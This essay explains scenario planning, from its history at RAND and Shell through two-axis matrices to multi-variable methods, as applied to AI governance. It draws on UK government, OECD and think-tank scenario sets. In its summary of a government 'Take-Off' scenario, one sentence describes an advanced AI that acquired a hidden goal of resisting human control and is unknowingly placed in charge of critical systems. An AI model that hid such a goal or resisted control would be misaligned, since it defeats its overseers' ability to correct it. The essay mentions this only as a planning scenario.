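# Scenario planning with signposts as a test of AI governance

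## What scenario planning is and why it is applied to AI governance

Scenario planning is a method for making decisions about a future that nobody can predict with confidence. Planners write several accounts of what could happen, work out what they would need to do in each, and watch for signs of which account events are starting to resemble. The method grew out of American military research in the 1950s, and the oil company Shell brought it into business around 1970. Governments and research institutes now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), often to ask whether laws, regulators and public bodies could keep up.

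### Scenarios, forecasts and deep uncertainty

A scenario is a consistent description of one way the future could turn out, written to explore that possibility rather than predict it. A forecast is an estimate of how likely a defined outcome is by a given date, and someone can later score its accuracy.

A hypothetical regulator must inspect every advanced AI model before its developer may sell it, and has enough staff to inspect ten models a year. A forecaster might tell the director that there is a 30 per cent chance that more than fifty models will arrive in 2030. In January 2031, anybody can count the submissions and score the forecast. A scenario writer would instead describe a 2030 in which computing has become cheap, hundreds of small firms, most of them abroad, adapt models that others give away, and developers wait two years for an inspection. The scenario has no probability attached,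 and it is useful if it leads the director to ask what the inspectors would do in that situation.

Usage in the field is looser than this. In *The current state of scenario development*, a 2007 survey of techniques, Bishop, Hines and Collins found more than two dozen definitions of "scenario" and noted that practitioners apply the word to almost any alternative future, even one that isn't told as a story.

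The regulator example also illustrates the difference between risk and deep uncertainty. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and can agree on the odds, usually because they have records of many similar cases. The number of inspectors off sick next winter is an example. Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the range of outcomes. An example is the number of companies that will be building advanced AI in 2030. One expert expects three giants, another expects hundreds of small firms, and there is no record of similar cases that would settle the question. A forecaster can still give a number, but an equally well-informed colleague may give a very different one.

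Shell's managers met the same difficulty. Wack (1985), who had led the company's work on its business environment for a decade, described in *Scenarios* how executives routinely chose whether to stake $5 million or $50 million on oil exploration. They could not know what a well held before drilling, but they had geological theory, comparisons with similar rock structures and familiar ways of spreading the risk. The same executives could not use an early set of scenarios because it gave them no such basis for judgement. The term "deep uncertainty" fits what Wack described, though he did not use it.

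Wack complained that forecasts are right most of the time, which leads people to trust them, but wrong at the turning points where an organisation most needs them. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast from five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1 per cent in 1982. It shrank by 1.8 per cent. Wack wanted planners to stop looking for the one right projection. The philosopher and scenario planner Jay Ogilvy takes a milder position in Stratfor's *Scenario planning and strategic forecasting* (2015), arguing that planners should predict what they can, such as the ageing of Japan's population, and use scenarios for the rest. For AI, the milder position looks like the better one, since some of the inputs follow steady trends. The computation used to train leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010.

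### From nuclear war to corporate strategy

Most histories of scenario planning begin with Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that worked for the military. In the 1950s Kahn wrote stories of how a nuclear war might start and unfold, and called them scenarios. *Scenario planning*, a short history by SRI (formerly the Stanford Research Institute), also credits Kahn and counts SRI among the first to formalise the technique for businesses and governments. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) uses archives to trace how the technique moved out of the military. By the mid-1960s Kahn had widened his subject from war to economics and society, and in December 1969 his Hudson Institute began a study of the future of the corporation. The study found a ready audience because many corporate planners had come to believe that their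 computer-assisted forecasts only extended past trends.

Shell was one of the companies with doubts. Since 1965 it had run a planning system that looked six years ahead, and an experimental study of the year 2000 had suggested that oil would shift from a buyers' market to a sellers' market. Pierre Wack, then at Shell's French subsidiary, knew Kahn's work and applied it to two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open up its oil market. Two outcomes for each gave four scenarios. Wack concluded that the scenarios did not help with decisions, because combining obvious uncertainties produced only "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting strategic solutions".

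He came away from the attempt with a habit of separating the uncertain from the "predetermined", meaning events that have already happened but whose consequences have yet to arrive. For example, when heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, people downstream at Benares can know days ahead that the water is coming. Wack's team then examined each oil producer. No country had both ample reserves and the ability to spend much more oil income, so none had a reason to pump as much as the consuming countries were counting on. In September 1972 the team showed Shell's top managers a set of scenarios with a supply disruption in 1975. The disruption came earlier than that, in the autumn of 1973.

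The method's reputation rests on this success story, but there are reasons to discount it somewhat. Wack himself estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios. Fosbrook quotes the former Shell planner Angela Wilkinson and the executive Roland Kupers, who called the evidence for a direct link between scenarios and strategy "circumstantial, at best".

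Peter Schwartz, who ran scenario planning at Shell from 1982 to 1986, did the most to spread it. In 1987 he co-founded Global Business Network, a consulting firm in Berkeley, California, with Ogilvy, the writer Stewart Brand, Napier Collyns and others. Collyns had also come from Shell, according to strategy+business. Schwartz's book *The Art of the Long View* (1991) introduced a wide readership to the firm's version of scenario planning, which centres on the scenario matrix, a grid of four scenarios that planners make by crossing two uncertainties. This version became so popular that, according to Bishop and colleagues, most practitioners do not know that other techniques exist.

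Sources disagree about who devised the matrix. Bishop and colleagues credit Wack in the 1970s, while Wendy Schultz, Christian Crews and Richard Lum, writing in the Journal of Futures Studies in 2012, credit Ogilvy. Both papers name Schwartz as the populariser. Wack has the stronger claim to the grid itself, because his French example dates from around 1970, before Ogilvy entered the field. Ogilvy left a philosophy post at Yale for SRI in 1979, according to his Stratfor biography. The earliest matrix in Ogilvy's own article is one for a Detroit carmaker in 1984, and he does not claim the invention. The article also describes a workshop procedure in which participants list factors and vote on them, which Wack did not describe for France. The two camps may be crediting different things, one the diagram and the other the procedure. Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014), in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario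 method*, note that researchers call the matrix the "standard" approach, even though it is close to the exercise that Wack had found of little use to decision makers.

### The parts of an exercise

Five terms recur in every exercise of this type. A critical uncertainty is a factor that is very important to the question and highly uncertain. An axis is a critical uncertainty drawn as a line between two contrasting but plausible outcomes. UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, gives the example of the pace of AI adoption, with "rapid, equitable adoption" at one end and "slow, uneven adoption" at the other. A stress test runs a policy or institution through each scenario to find where it fails. Ogilvy compares it to putting a model aircraft in a wind tunnel. A signpost is an observable event or measurement that is more likely under some scenarios than others. A trigger is a signpost value,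 agreed in advance, at which an organisation reviews its plan or acts.

The invented regulator's staff could start by listing everything that might upset their inspections and choosing two critical uncertainties: how much it costs to build an advanced model, and whether developers give their models away or keep them in-house. Each uncertainty becomes an axis, and crossing the two axes gives four scenarios. The staff then stress-test the inspection rule. It works if models are expensive to build and kept in-house, because only a handful of companies submit any. If models are cheap to build and given away, the rule fails because three hundred arrive in a year and inspectors can deal with only ten. As a signpost of that second scenario, the staff choose the number of months between the release of the best closed model and the release of the first free model to match it. Finally, they agree on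 a trigger: if the gap falls below six months, the director asks parliament for the power to inspect a sample instead of every model.

Real proposals for AI policy take the same form. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), suggests that planners who assume slow progress should revisit that assumption if AI systems come to automate more than half of AI research.

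### Robustness and adaptability

A stress test can show how robust and how adaptable a policy is. A policy is robust if it performs acceptably across many scenarios without a change of plan. It is adaptable if the people running it can notice that conditions have changed, decide on a response and carry it out in time.

A policy can be robust without being adaptable, and vice versa. Suppose the law in the regulator's country makes whoever puts an AI system into service pay for the harm it does. This law works tolerably well whether three companies build AI or three hundred, and whatever technique they use. But no official has the job of reviewing it and parliament would need years to amend it, so it is robust but barely adaptable. Now suppose developers must submit a model for inspection if its training computation exceeds a set threshold. Sarma and colleagues call such thresholds crude, because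 the same computation can produce different capabilities and developers can deliberately stay just under the threshold. Any one threshold will fail in several of the scenarios, but if the director reviews the evidence every quarter and can change the threshold the next day, the rule is adaptable without being robust.

Which of these a government should want depends largely on lead time, the time between observing a signpost and the arrival of the development it warns of. Ogilvy advises looking first for a strategy that works in every scenario, and relying on signposts and a rehearsed switch only when there is none. By contrast, the RAND review's summary ranks flexibility and adaptiveness as particularly critical and warns that static investments will not suffice if progress speeds up. Later, the review says that on the shortest timelines the window for adjusting policy may be narrow, which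 supports robust preparation. The two passages are less contradictory than they look, because fast change makes fixed plans outdated and very fast change also leaves no time to replace them.

### Why AI attracts the method

AI experts disagree by decades about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. In a paper drafted by language models and checked by researchers, Sarma and colleagues collected estimates for AGI, which they define as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. In early 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction website, expected AGI in about 2033. Some heads of leading AI companies expected it within one to four years.

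Part of this spread comes from definitions. Metaculus needs criteria that anyone can check, and these set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI. The researchers who gave 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task gave 2116 when asked about the full automation of labour. That 69-year gap reflects how people respond to questions more than it reflects anything about AI. Much disagreement remains even when the terms are fixed. The review describes people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, who reach very different conclusions. The estimates have also moved towards earlier dates under every method in the review. The survey median of 2047 had been 2060 a year earlier, and the Metaculus figure was about 2070 in 2020.

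A second dispute is about how quickly a capability has effects once it exists. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but American factories took two to four decades to turn electricity into higher productivity across whole sectors. Some economists therefore accept early dates for the technology and still expect the economy to change only in the 2040s or later. A labour ministry could plan around such a delay, but a security agency may have to respond to a dangerous capability before it is on sale.

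Rules, meanwhile, take years to make. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared between those dates. Even people who only describe the technology struggle to keep up with it. The *International AI Safety Report*, an annual assessment by a large group of experts, came out in January 2025 and needed two updates before the end of that year.

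A legislature that waits for experts to agree may therefore act too late, and one that writes its law around a single date is relying on one group of experts to be right. Sarma and colleagues point to defence planners, who face the same problem: they disagree about the odds of a war over Taiwan but prepare for one anyway. The analogy is imperfect because a defence ministry has a large standing budget for contingencies and most AI regulators do not, so someone still has to decide which scenarios to fund.

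Whether scenario planning is worth the effort for AI depends on whether it helps people foresee AI developments and whether it reveals if institutions can adapt to them. It can do one without the other. Wack's team foresaw an oil disruption, but most of Shell carried on as before. The invented regulator could learn that its inspectors can handle at most ten models a year, even if none of its four scenarios happens.

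## Choosing two variables and building four scenarios

Guides to the scenario matrix describe mostly the same procedure. A team chooses a question and a date, lists the forces that could change the answer, ranks them, uses the top two as the axes of a matrix, and writes a story for each of the four combinations. The hardest judgements are which two variables to choose and what the ends of each axis stand for.

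### From a question to two axes

The invented regulator's staff might start with the question "Will we be able to inspect every advanced model before it goes on sale in 2030?" The date belongs in the question because it affects what counts as uncertain. The number of trained inspectors, for example, is nearly fixed for next year but very uncertain for 2045. It therefore makes more sense to set the date first, though guides differ on this. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, lists the time horizon after the ranking of drivers. *N-factorial scenarios* (Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues, 2024) reproduces eight stages from a 2011 book by Wright and Cairns, who set the timescale at the start.

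The team next lists the drivers. *Building scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy* (Dammers, van ’t Klooster and colleagues, 2019), a guide for the Dutch government's environmental assessment agency, defines driving forces as developments that strongly affect an issue but that the responsible policymakers can barely influence. Teams often search under five headings (socio-cultural, technological, economic, environmental and political) so that a group of engineers, for example, doesn't list only technology. Wright and Cairns ask people to work alone before sharing their ideas, and then to group related items. The team writes down two extreme but plausible outcomes for each group before ranking anything, because an item like "AI rules abroad" can't be scored until someone has said what those rules might be.

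Then the team ranks the drivers. In UNDP's procedure, members discuss each driver and score it from 1 to 5 for impact and for certainty. Impact covers how many people and sectors a driver affects and how deeply. Certainty depends mainly on how much the team agrees on how the driver will develop. The regulator's staff might produce the invented scores below, where a certainty score of 5 means very uncertain.

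| Driver | Impact | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Whether developers give models away | 5 | 5 |
| Cost of building an advanced model | 5 | 4 |
| Shortage of trained inspectors | 5 | 1 |
| Rules in neighbouring countries | 3 | 4 |
| Public trust in AI | 2 | 4 |

The first two variables become the axes. The shortage of inspectors matters just as much, but everybody expects it, so all four scenarios include it.

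These scores are judgements, and agreement within a team is a poor measure of certainty. An assumption that everyone on the team shares scores as certain and never becomes an axis. A team drafting AI rules in 2021 could easily have agreed that each AI system would have one specific purpose, and so have left general-purpose chatbots out of its scenarios. UNDP tells teams to beware of overconfidence and to check their scores against data, but they can check only if data exist. Under its advice, the ranking also favours drivers that are difficult to pair, because the two axes are supposed to be independent and drivers with many links to other drivers tend to score high on impact.

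Using only two variables keeps the number of scenarios manageable. Dammers and colleagues point out that seven drivers, each of which can rise or fall, give 2⁷ = 128 combinations. Methods with more axes exist, but they need a way to narrow down the combinations.

The last decision is how to define the ends of each axis. UNDP's axis for the pace of AI adoption has a problem because its ends, "rapid, equitable" and "slow, uneven", combine speed and fairness. This leaves out rapid but uneven adoption, in which rich firms race ahead of everybody else. Later in the guide, UNDP crosses an axis from fast to slow with one for social cohesion, and the missing future appears as a quadrant of technological elites and marginalised communities.

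Roth and colleagues set a stricter standard. They want the two ends of an axis to exclude each other and together cover every possibility, and they criticise Bodrožić and Adler's matrix on digital technology for failing it. One axis of that matrix runs from laissez-faire policy to a proactive state that builds new economic systems, which leaves out socialist central planning. The criticism is correct, but a European ministry could ignore Soviet-style planning with little loss. A useful contrast matters more than completeness, and a gap does much harm only if the missing outcome is likely, as rapid and uneven adoption is.

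### Checking the four combinations

Before writing the scenarios, the team checks that all four combinations could happen. Wright and Cairns treat an implausible combination as a sign that the two factors are not independent. They recommend merging the two into a single axis and choosing another factor from the ranking as the second axis. For the regulator, the new second axis would probably be the rules in neighbouring countries.

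Two axes are independent if learning how one turned out doesn't change how likely you think each outcome of the other is. Suppose each axis ends up either high or low, and the first is high with probability p and the second with probability q. If they are independent, the probability that both are high is pq.

If they are correlated, the chance is different. The covariance of two yes/no variables is the probability that both are high minus pq. Their correlation, r, is that covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, which are √(p(1−p)) and √(q(1−q)). Rearranging gives:

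P(both high) = pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

Suppose that each axis is as likely to be high as low, so p = q = 0.5. With no correlation, every quadrant gets 25%. With a correlation of 0.6, the chance that both axes are high is 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.25, or 40%. The first axis is high half of the time, which leaves 10% for the quadrant where the first is high and the second low. The opposite mixed quadrant also gets 10%, and the quadrant where both are low gets the remaining 40%. At a correlation of 0.9, each matching quadrant gets 47.5% and each mixed one gets 2.5%, so the team still writes four scenarios but its two axes are nearly the same axis.

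Looking for implausible quadrants would not catch a correlation of 0.6, because a quadrant with a 10% chance is still plausible. A more sensitive check is to ask team members whether they would change their estimate for the second axis if they knew the result of the first. In the example, learning that the first is high raises the chance that the second is high from 50% to 80%. If most members would change their estimates that much, the team should look for another axis.

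Even if the two axes are independent, the four quadrants may not be equally likely. If one axis has an 80% chance of being high and the other has a 70% chance, the quadrants have probabilities of 56%, 24%, 14% and 6%. In that case, the problem is that the ranking selected drivers that were not very uncertain.

A planner could fairly object that scenarios carry no probabilities, and that a 10% future may deserve more preparation than a 40% one. A regulator may well want to rehearse an unlikely disaster, but it should choose that disaster deliberately. Correlated axes produce unlikely scenarios by accident, and the grid displays them at the same size as the likely ones. Experts will not agree on p, q or r under deep uncertainty, so the formula works best as a check on what one team believes.

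Whether two variables are correlated can also depend on the scale of the question. Dammers and colleagues describe scenarios for Dutch water management that crossed economic growth with climate change. A boom in the Netherlands alone would barely warm the planet, so the axes look independent. But a worldwide boom would raise both Dutch incomes and global emissions, so the axes would be correlated.

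### Four futures for the AI market

Once the team has chosen the axes, it writes the narratives. In the Wright and Cairns procedure, each small group takes one quadrant and works out the main events, their order, who acts and why. UNDP suggests starting with the two axes, adding the other drivers and then asking how governments, businesses and communities would respond.

In December, Maximilian Gahntz, a senior fellow at Mozilla, applied the matrix to the AI market in *Who Wins AI?* (2026). He asked who will capture the money that AI makes and what Europe could do about it. His first axis is commoditisation, meaning how interchangeable AI models become. The second is capital barriers, meaning how much money it takes to build a competitive model.

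| | Low capital barriers | High capital barriers |
|---|---|---|
| **Models interchangeable** | Generic AI | Brent Crude AI |
| **Models not interchangeable** | Specialized Frontiers | Big AI |

In the Generic AI scenario, models are like medicines whose patents have expired. Training and running a capable model becomes much cheaper, and many companies catch up with the leaders. Profits move to the firms that build applications and reach customers. Europe's lack of leading AI labs is no longer a handicap, but European AI still runs on foreign chips and in the data centres of the hyperscalers, the few giant cloud companies. A government that had spent heavily on a national champion model would own something everybody can get cheaply, and would still depend on the same chips and cloud companies.

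Brent Crude AI takes its name from the oil market, where barrels are interchangeable but drilling is so expensive that only huge companies can do it. In this scenario, most of the value goes to whoever owns the infrastructure. European application developers have an opportunity because they can make model suppliers compete for their business. Policymakers' priority would be to keep switching between suppliers easy and to watch the few producers closely.

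In the Big AI scenario, scaling continues to improve models. Each generation needs more computing power, proprietary data and capital than the last, and only companies with a hyperscaler's money can compete. Gahntz argues that this is the only scenario of the four that justifies the leading labs' current valuations. Application developers risk being squeezed by suppliers that enter their markets. Europe can only manage its dependence, which in practice would mean negotiating terms of access for its firms and public services.

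In Specialized Frontiers, general-purpose models are largely interchangeable, but some firms hold lasting leads in particular fields because they have exclusive data and work closely with an industry. Gahntz thinks Europe would be strongest in this scenario because of its industrial base. Access to factory or hospital data would become a central policy question. A few companies would still control chips and cloud computing.

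The matrix is most useful for comparing the four scenarios. Providers of chips and computing power win in all of them, so Gahntz looks for policies that would help in all or most of them. His list includes interoperability requirements, lower costs of switching between cloud providers, public purchasing that supports alternatives, and conditions on public AI spending. In scenario planning, these are candidates for robustness, but only against changes in the two variables on the axes. An American ban on chip exports to Europe, for example, could upset all four scenarios.

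People often use a single vivid scenario instead of four. Frederike Kaltheuner (2026), in *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, criticises a widely read scenario in which Europe falls behind in AI and becomes economically devastated and politically irrelevant. Its writers, a group of investors, AI researchers and think-tank staff, propose a wartime-scale build-out of computing capacity with American cloud companies in return for guaranteed access to the best models. Kaltheuner objects that they describe the harm from ignoring the danger but leave out the harm from acting on it if their assumptions are wrong, including deeper dependence on three American cloud providers. Their scenario is close to Gahntz's Big AI. The proposal looks riskier when compared against the other three quadrants, because it conflicts with opening up the cloud market, one of the few moves that Gahntz expects to help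 in almost every scenario.

Gahntz's axes may not be independent. If models become cheap to build, more companies will build them, and more competitors usually means more interchangeable products. High capital barriers help the leaders stay ahead. Both effects make Generic AI and Big AI more likely than the two mixed quadrants. Gahntz gives a mechanism for each mixed quadrant, costly production of a uniform good in one and exclusive data in the other. These mechanisms show that the mixed quadrants are possible, but they could still be less likely than the other two. If the two outcomes on each axis were equally likely, and the correlation between low barriers and interchangeability were 0.6, Europe's best scenario would have a 10% chance.

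Specialized Frontiers also doesn't fit neatly on its axis. It is classed as "not interchangeable", although its general-purpose models are largely interchangeable and only the specialised ones differ. A reader trying to place the world on this axis would first have to decide which models to count.

### Axes outside and inside an institution's control

Under the Dutch definition, a driving force is largely beyond the influence of the policymakers who use the scenarios. Gahntz's capital axis mostly qualifies. Bruegel, a Brussels economics think tank, argued in a 2024 policy brief that neither constraining big technology companies nor increasing public investment could remove the barrier of rising training costs. The commoditisation axis qualifies less well, because Gahntz recommends laws requiring interoperability, which could make models easier to swap. By passing such laws, the European Union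 would partly choose its own position on the grid.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published a matrix in 2024. One axis is how far the global system for governing AI prioritises safety and responsibility, and the other is how far it prioritises inclusion and access. The ideal scenario has both, the worst has neither, and in each of the remaining two the system secures one at the expense of the other. Both axes run from bad to good, so anybody can tell which quadrant is best without reading the narratives. The scenarios in Gahntz's grid have no such built-in order. An investor in a leading lab would hope for Big AI, while a European start-up that builds on other companies' models would prefer almost any other scenario.

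Axes made from goals can be useful. Dammers and colleagues distinguish contextual scenarios, which explore outside forces, from policy scenarios, which explore desirable futures and ways to reach them. For policy scenarios, they accept axes drawn from policy objectives and cite a 2006 study that crossed European competitiveness with cohesion between regions. Similarly, the OECD's matrix could help delegates discuss whether strict safety rules would shut out poorer countries. It is much less useful for finding out whether an institution can cope, because the quadrants are defined by how well governance works.

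The invented regulator could make the same mistake. Suppose its staff chose the speed of AI progress and the effectiveness of regulation as their two variables. Inspections would cope with rapid progress in the scenario where regulation is effective, but only because the staff had assumed so when they defined that scenario.

Dammers and colleagues advise applying the same new policy in every scenario, because otherwise nobody can separate its effects from those of the driving forces. Suppose inspectors check only a sample of models in the scenario where models are cheap, but check every model in the scenario where they are expensive. A bad result in the first scenario could then come from the cheap models or from the sampling.

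Policy can still serve as an axis if its ends are specific sets of measures instead of results. A Dutch study of the North Sea combined fast and slow development of the economy, population and technology with two policies. One was government policy as it stood in 2015, and the other added measures towards the Paris climate goals and the United Nations' sustainability goals. The study paired each policy with both rates of development, so it could compare the policies under the same conditions. It found, for example, that the greener policy produced a larger network of protected nature when development was fast. However, this design leaves only one axis for outside conditions, so it tests each policy under two sets of conditions instead of four.

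What counts as "outside" depends on who is planning. A Dutch ministry has to take European climate policy as given, while the European Commission can help choose it. Likewise, a small country cannot decide how the world governs AI, so its government could reasonably use the OECD's four scenarios as outside conditions for testing its own AI law. The OECD's members acting together have much more say over which of the four they end up in.

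Keeping policy out of the scenarios altogether is difficult. Textbooks recommend it so that policymakers can test their plans against conditions they did not create. Dammers and colleagues reply that nobody can describe a country's future economy without its economic policy. One of their compromises is to assume that the government will continue the policies it has already approved and funded. Such scenarios become less believable over time, as problems accumulate and the imagined government does not respond. This flaw is tolerable in a stress test of an AI law, since the accumulated problems show where the law needs changing.

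### How planners read and use the matrix

Teams that follow the same steps can still disagree about how to read the diagram they have drawn. Ramirez and Wilkinson found that interpretations vary considerably even among planners from the same school, and they contrast two readings, which their title calls "grid" and "frames". The label "grid" suggests a map on which each axis is a scale and every position has a meaning, so the world could end up near the middle or drift from one quadrant into the next. "Frames" suggests that each quadrant is a complete view of a different world and that the space between quadrants has no meaning.

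Gahntz's matrix allows both readings. He describes the axes as matters of degree, which suits a map, but gives each quadrant its own title, image and story. Anyone who wants to calculate the chance of each quadrant has to read the matrix as a map and say where "cheap" ends and "expensive" begins, but that line can stay vague if the aim is only to have managers imagine working in Brent Crude AI.

Susan van 't Klooster, who co-wrote the Dutch guide, and her colleague van Asselt found similar confusion when they spent two years following professional futurists at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research who were building and using scenario axes. The axes are meant to bring people with different views of the future into line, but the futurists used them in three different ways. Some treated the axes as a backbone, the textbook view in which the two variables hold the scenarios together.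 Others treated them as a foundation to build on, or as scaffolding that helps construction along. People with these different views can easily disagree over whether a detail that doesn't fit the axes is a mistake. The study covered only one institute, but watching people at work gives better evidence on this point than the assurances in handbooks.

The guide that van 't Klooster later co-wrote treats the axes as scaffolding. It warns that choosing them often causes long disagreements and that people find them restrictive, and it advises teams to remove them once the scenarios are complete. This gives the writers more freedom, but it makes the scenarios harder to use for testing an institution, because it is less clear which variables separate one scenario from another, and so which ones an official should watch.

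Defenders of the matrix answer that groups can use it because it is simple. *Scenario Building*, a short description from the French foresight organisation Futuribles, describes the technique as collective and lists group diversity, flexibility and speed among its hallmarks. A minister, an engineer and a trade unionist can all grasp two questions with two answers each, but not 128 combinations. A set of four scenarios also has no obvious middle one. Dammers and colleagues report that when planners offered a high, a middle and a low scenario, users tended to treat the middle one as a prediction and ignore the others, and were surprised when events turned out differently.

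Working in groups also has a drawback. Roth and colleagues cite a warning from Chermack and Coons that when many people have equal input, the result can drift towards the average and contain little that is new. Using agreement as a measure of certainty makes this worse, because an idea that only one person takes seriously rarely gets enough points to become an axis. Wright and Cairns' rule that people list drivers alone before they meet is an easy but partial remedy.

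FoAM's *2x2 Uncertainty*, a practitioners' guide from a network of arts and research studios, says the technique produces rich narratives, but that they tend to be exaggerated versions of the present. This is only partly a drawback for the invented regulator, because the director learns something useful if the inspection rule breaks down when today's trends are merely exaggerated. But a development that none of the staff listed as a driver will not appear in any of the four scenarios.

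## Building scenarios from more than two variables

A scenario matrix has room for two uncertainties. Every other driver either stays the same in all four scenarios or is decided by the writer of each one. Gahntz's axes, for example, cover the cost of AI models and how interchangeable they are, but not whether the models are safe, how many people lose their jobs to them, or whether the United States and China cooperate. If a writer adds mass redundancies to the Big AI scenario, readers can't tell whether the market structure caused them or the writer thought them likely anyway.

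More axes would fix this, but each two-ended axis doubles the number of combinations, so five axes give 32 and nine give 512. If the invented regulator's staff need one working day to test the inspection rule against a scenario, four scenarios take four working days and 512 take about two years. Planners who want more than two axes therefore need a defensible way to discard most of the combinations.

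### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

*AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), from the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), shows one way to build scenarios from more than two variables. GO-Science, which advises British ministers, drew up the scenarios quickly in 2023 to inform that November's AI Safety Summit. Over 70 experts from universities, industry and government contributed through workshops and reviews.

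Research and workshops produced 27 uncertainties, which the team grouped into five: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. For each, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. For capability, one outcome was gradual improvement in systems that answer requests under human oversight, and the other was an early form of AGI that can set its own goals. Two outcomes for each of the five uncertainties gave 32 combinations.

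To discard some of the 32 combinations, the team used morphological analysis, a method for problems with many interacting variables that are hard to quantify. Planners list the possible outcomes of each variable, then check every pair of outcomes from different variables. If two outcomes could not plausibly occur together, the planners drop every combination that contains both. Suppose a panel decides that countries would never cooperate closely while AI systems are unsafe. That judgement removes 8 combinations, because the other three variables have two possible outcomes each.

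Five axes form ten pairs, and each pair has four combinations of ends, so a panel makes 40 comparisons. That is more work than reading through all 32 full combinations, but the method saves much work on larger problems. Six variables with five possible outcomes each produce 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs of outcomes to check.

Checking outcomes in pairs can miss a conflict among three of them. For example, one company could dominate AI, models could be very expensive to build, and AI could be cheap for users. Any two of these could plausibly occur together, but a monopolist with high costs is unlikely to charge low prices.

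The checks left 13 combinations, and experts then voted to help choose the final five. The office wanted a diverse set, but the five scenarios with the most votes may resemble one another.

The biggest reduction came earlier, when the team clustered the 27 uncertainties. Even with only two outcomes each, they would have given about 134 million combinations. Clustering was unavoidable, but it tied together outcomes that can occur separately. The high end of the use axis combined everyday use of AI, governments that consult the public, and favourable public opinion. AI that is widely used but resented had no clear place on this axis, although one of the final scenarios describes businesses automating work despite a strong public backlash. UNDP's "rapid, equitable adoption" likewise combines speed and equity, which can occur separately.

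### The 2026 scenarios and their scores

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published a new set of scenarios, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). It has six uncertainties, because reviewers' comments led the team to separate how widely people use AI from its effect on jobs. The team also moved constraints such as computing power from the access axis to the capability axis. Six two-ended axes would give 64 combinations, but the office does not report a new round of elimination. Four of the five scenarios are rewritten from earlier ones. The office added the fifth, Augmented Growth, to balance risks with opportunities.

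Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. The scores span the plausible range for 2030 rather than absolute limits, so a capability score of 1 still means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. The table compares two of the scenarios.

| Uncertainty | Meaning of a 5 | Slow Burn | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks | 1 | 5 |
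| Distribution and model access | Many developers compete, and anyone can afford the best systems | 3 | 2 |
| Security | AI acts as intended and stays under human control | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | AI is used throughout the economy and has wide autonomy | 1 | 4 |
| Labour displacement | AI mostly replaces workers | 1 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | Countries agree on shared standards | 3 | 1 |

These are the scores on the scenarios' own pages. An annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access.

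In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because developers run short of computing power and good data. Firms use AI widely but control it tightly, partly because they worry about legal liability, and the people who lose their jobs are mainly junior staff. In Take-Off, AI systems automate AI research and improvement accelerates. From 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and a partnership between the American government and American companies controls access to them. During training, the most advanced system acquired a goal of resisting human control. Its operators are unaware of this and have put it in charge of critical systems.

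Two of the five scenarios score 1 for capability, two score 3 and one scores 5. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both score 3 for capability, but 2 and 4 respectively for labour displacement. A labour ministry comparing these two can see that equally capable AI might leave unemployment stable or push it to recession levels. A scenario matrix could show this only if one of its two axes were about jobs.

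### When the uncertainties are linked

According to the Government Office for Science's glossary, axes should be independent of each other, but in an annex the office describes links between 12 of the 15 possible pairs of these axes. For instance, higher capability tends to lower security because safety measures lag behind. Better security encourages adoption, and adoption makes job losses more likely. The office also says that it generally assumes in its scenarios that more capable AI will be more widely adopted.

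The assumed links between variables narrow the range of futures in the set, but they do not invalidate the exercise, because morphological analysis was designed for variables that interact. Independence matters more in a two-axis matrix, where every quadrant gets a scenario whether it is likely or not.

Every 2026 scenario with a capability score of 3 or more scores at least 4 for adoption, and neither scenario with a capability score of 1 scores more than 3 for adoption. So the set contains no future in which AI is very capable but few organisations rely on it. The office accepts that this could happen if access is heavily restricted or if legal, organisational and cultural barriers persist. Economists who expect AI to spread as slowly as electricity did would consider it one of the more likely outcomes. The original set included such a future, Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5 for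 capability and only 2 for use. In 2026 the office merged it into Take-Off, which scores 4 for adoption.

The top of the capability scale has a similar gap. The original set had two scenarios with a capability of 5, one scoring 1 for safety and the other 4. In the new set only Take-Off reaches 5, and it also has the lowest possible scores for security and cooperation and the highest for labour displacement. If a policy fails in Take-Off, officials will struggle to tell whether the cause was the AI's ability, its hidden goals, the arms race or mass unemployment. They also have no scenario in which superhuman AI stays under control but puts millions of people out of work.

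Five scenarios leave gaps, but a department could fill some of them with little work by changing one score in an existing scenario. Rewriting Take-Off with an adoption score of 2, for example, would show whether a policy only works if AI spreads quickly.

### Varying one factor or nine

Planners can avoid linked axes by using only one axis. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD, vary only AI progress, which stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If it stalls, AI systems in 2030 can do tasks that would take a person hours, but they need a lot of help. If it continues, they can do many professional tasks that would take a month. If it accelerates, they match or surpass people in most or all abilities. The paper gives arguments for and against the plausibility of a stall, and cites as a precedent passenger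 aircraft, which got much faster between 1930 and 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots. It concludes that the evidence cannot rule out any of the four scenarios, and it assigns them no probabilities.

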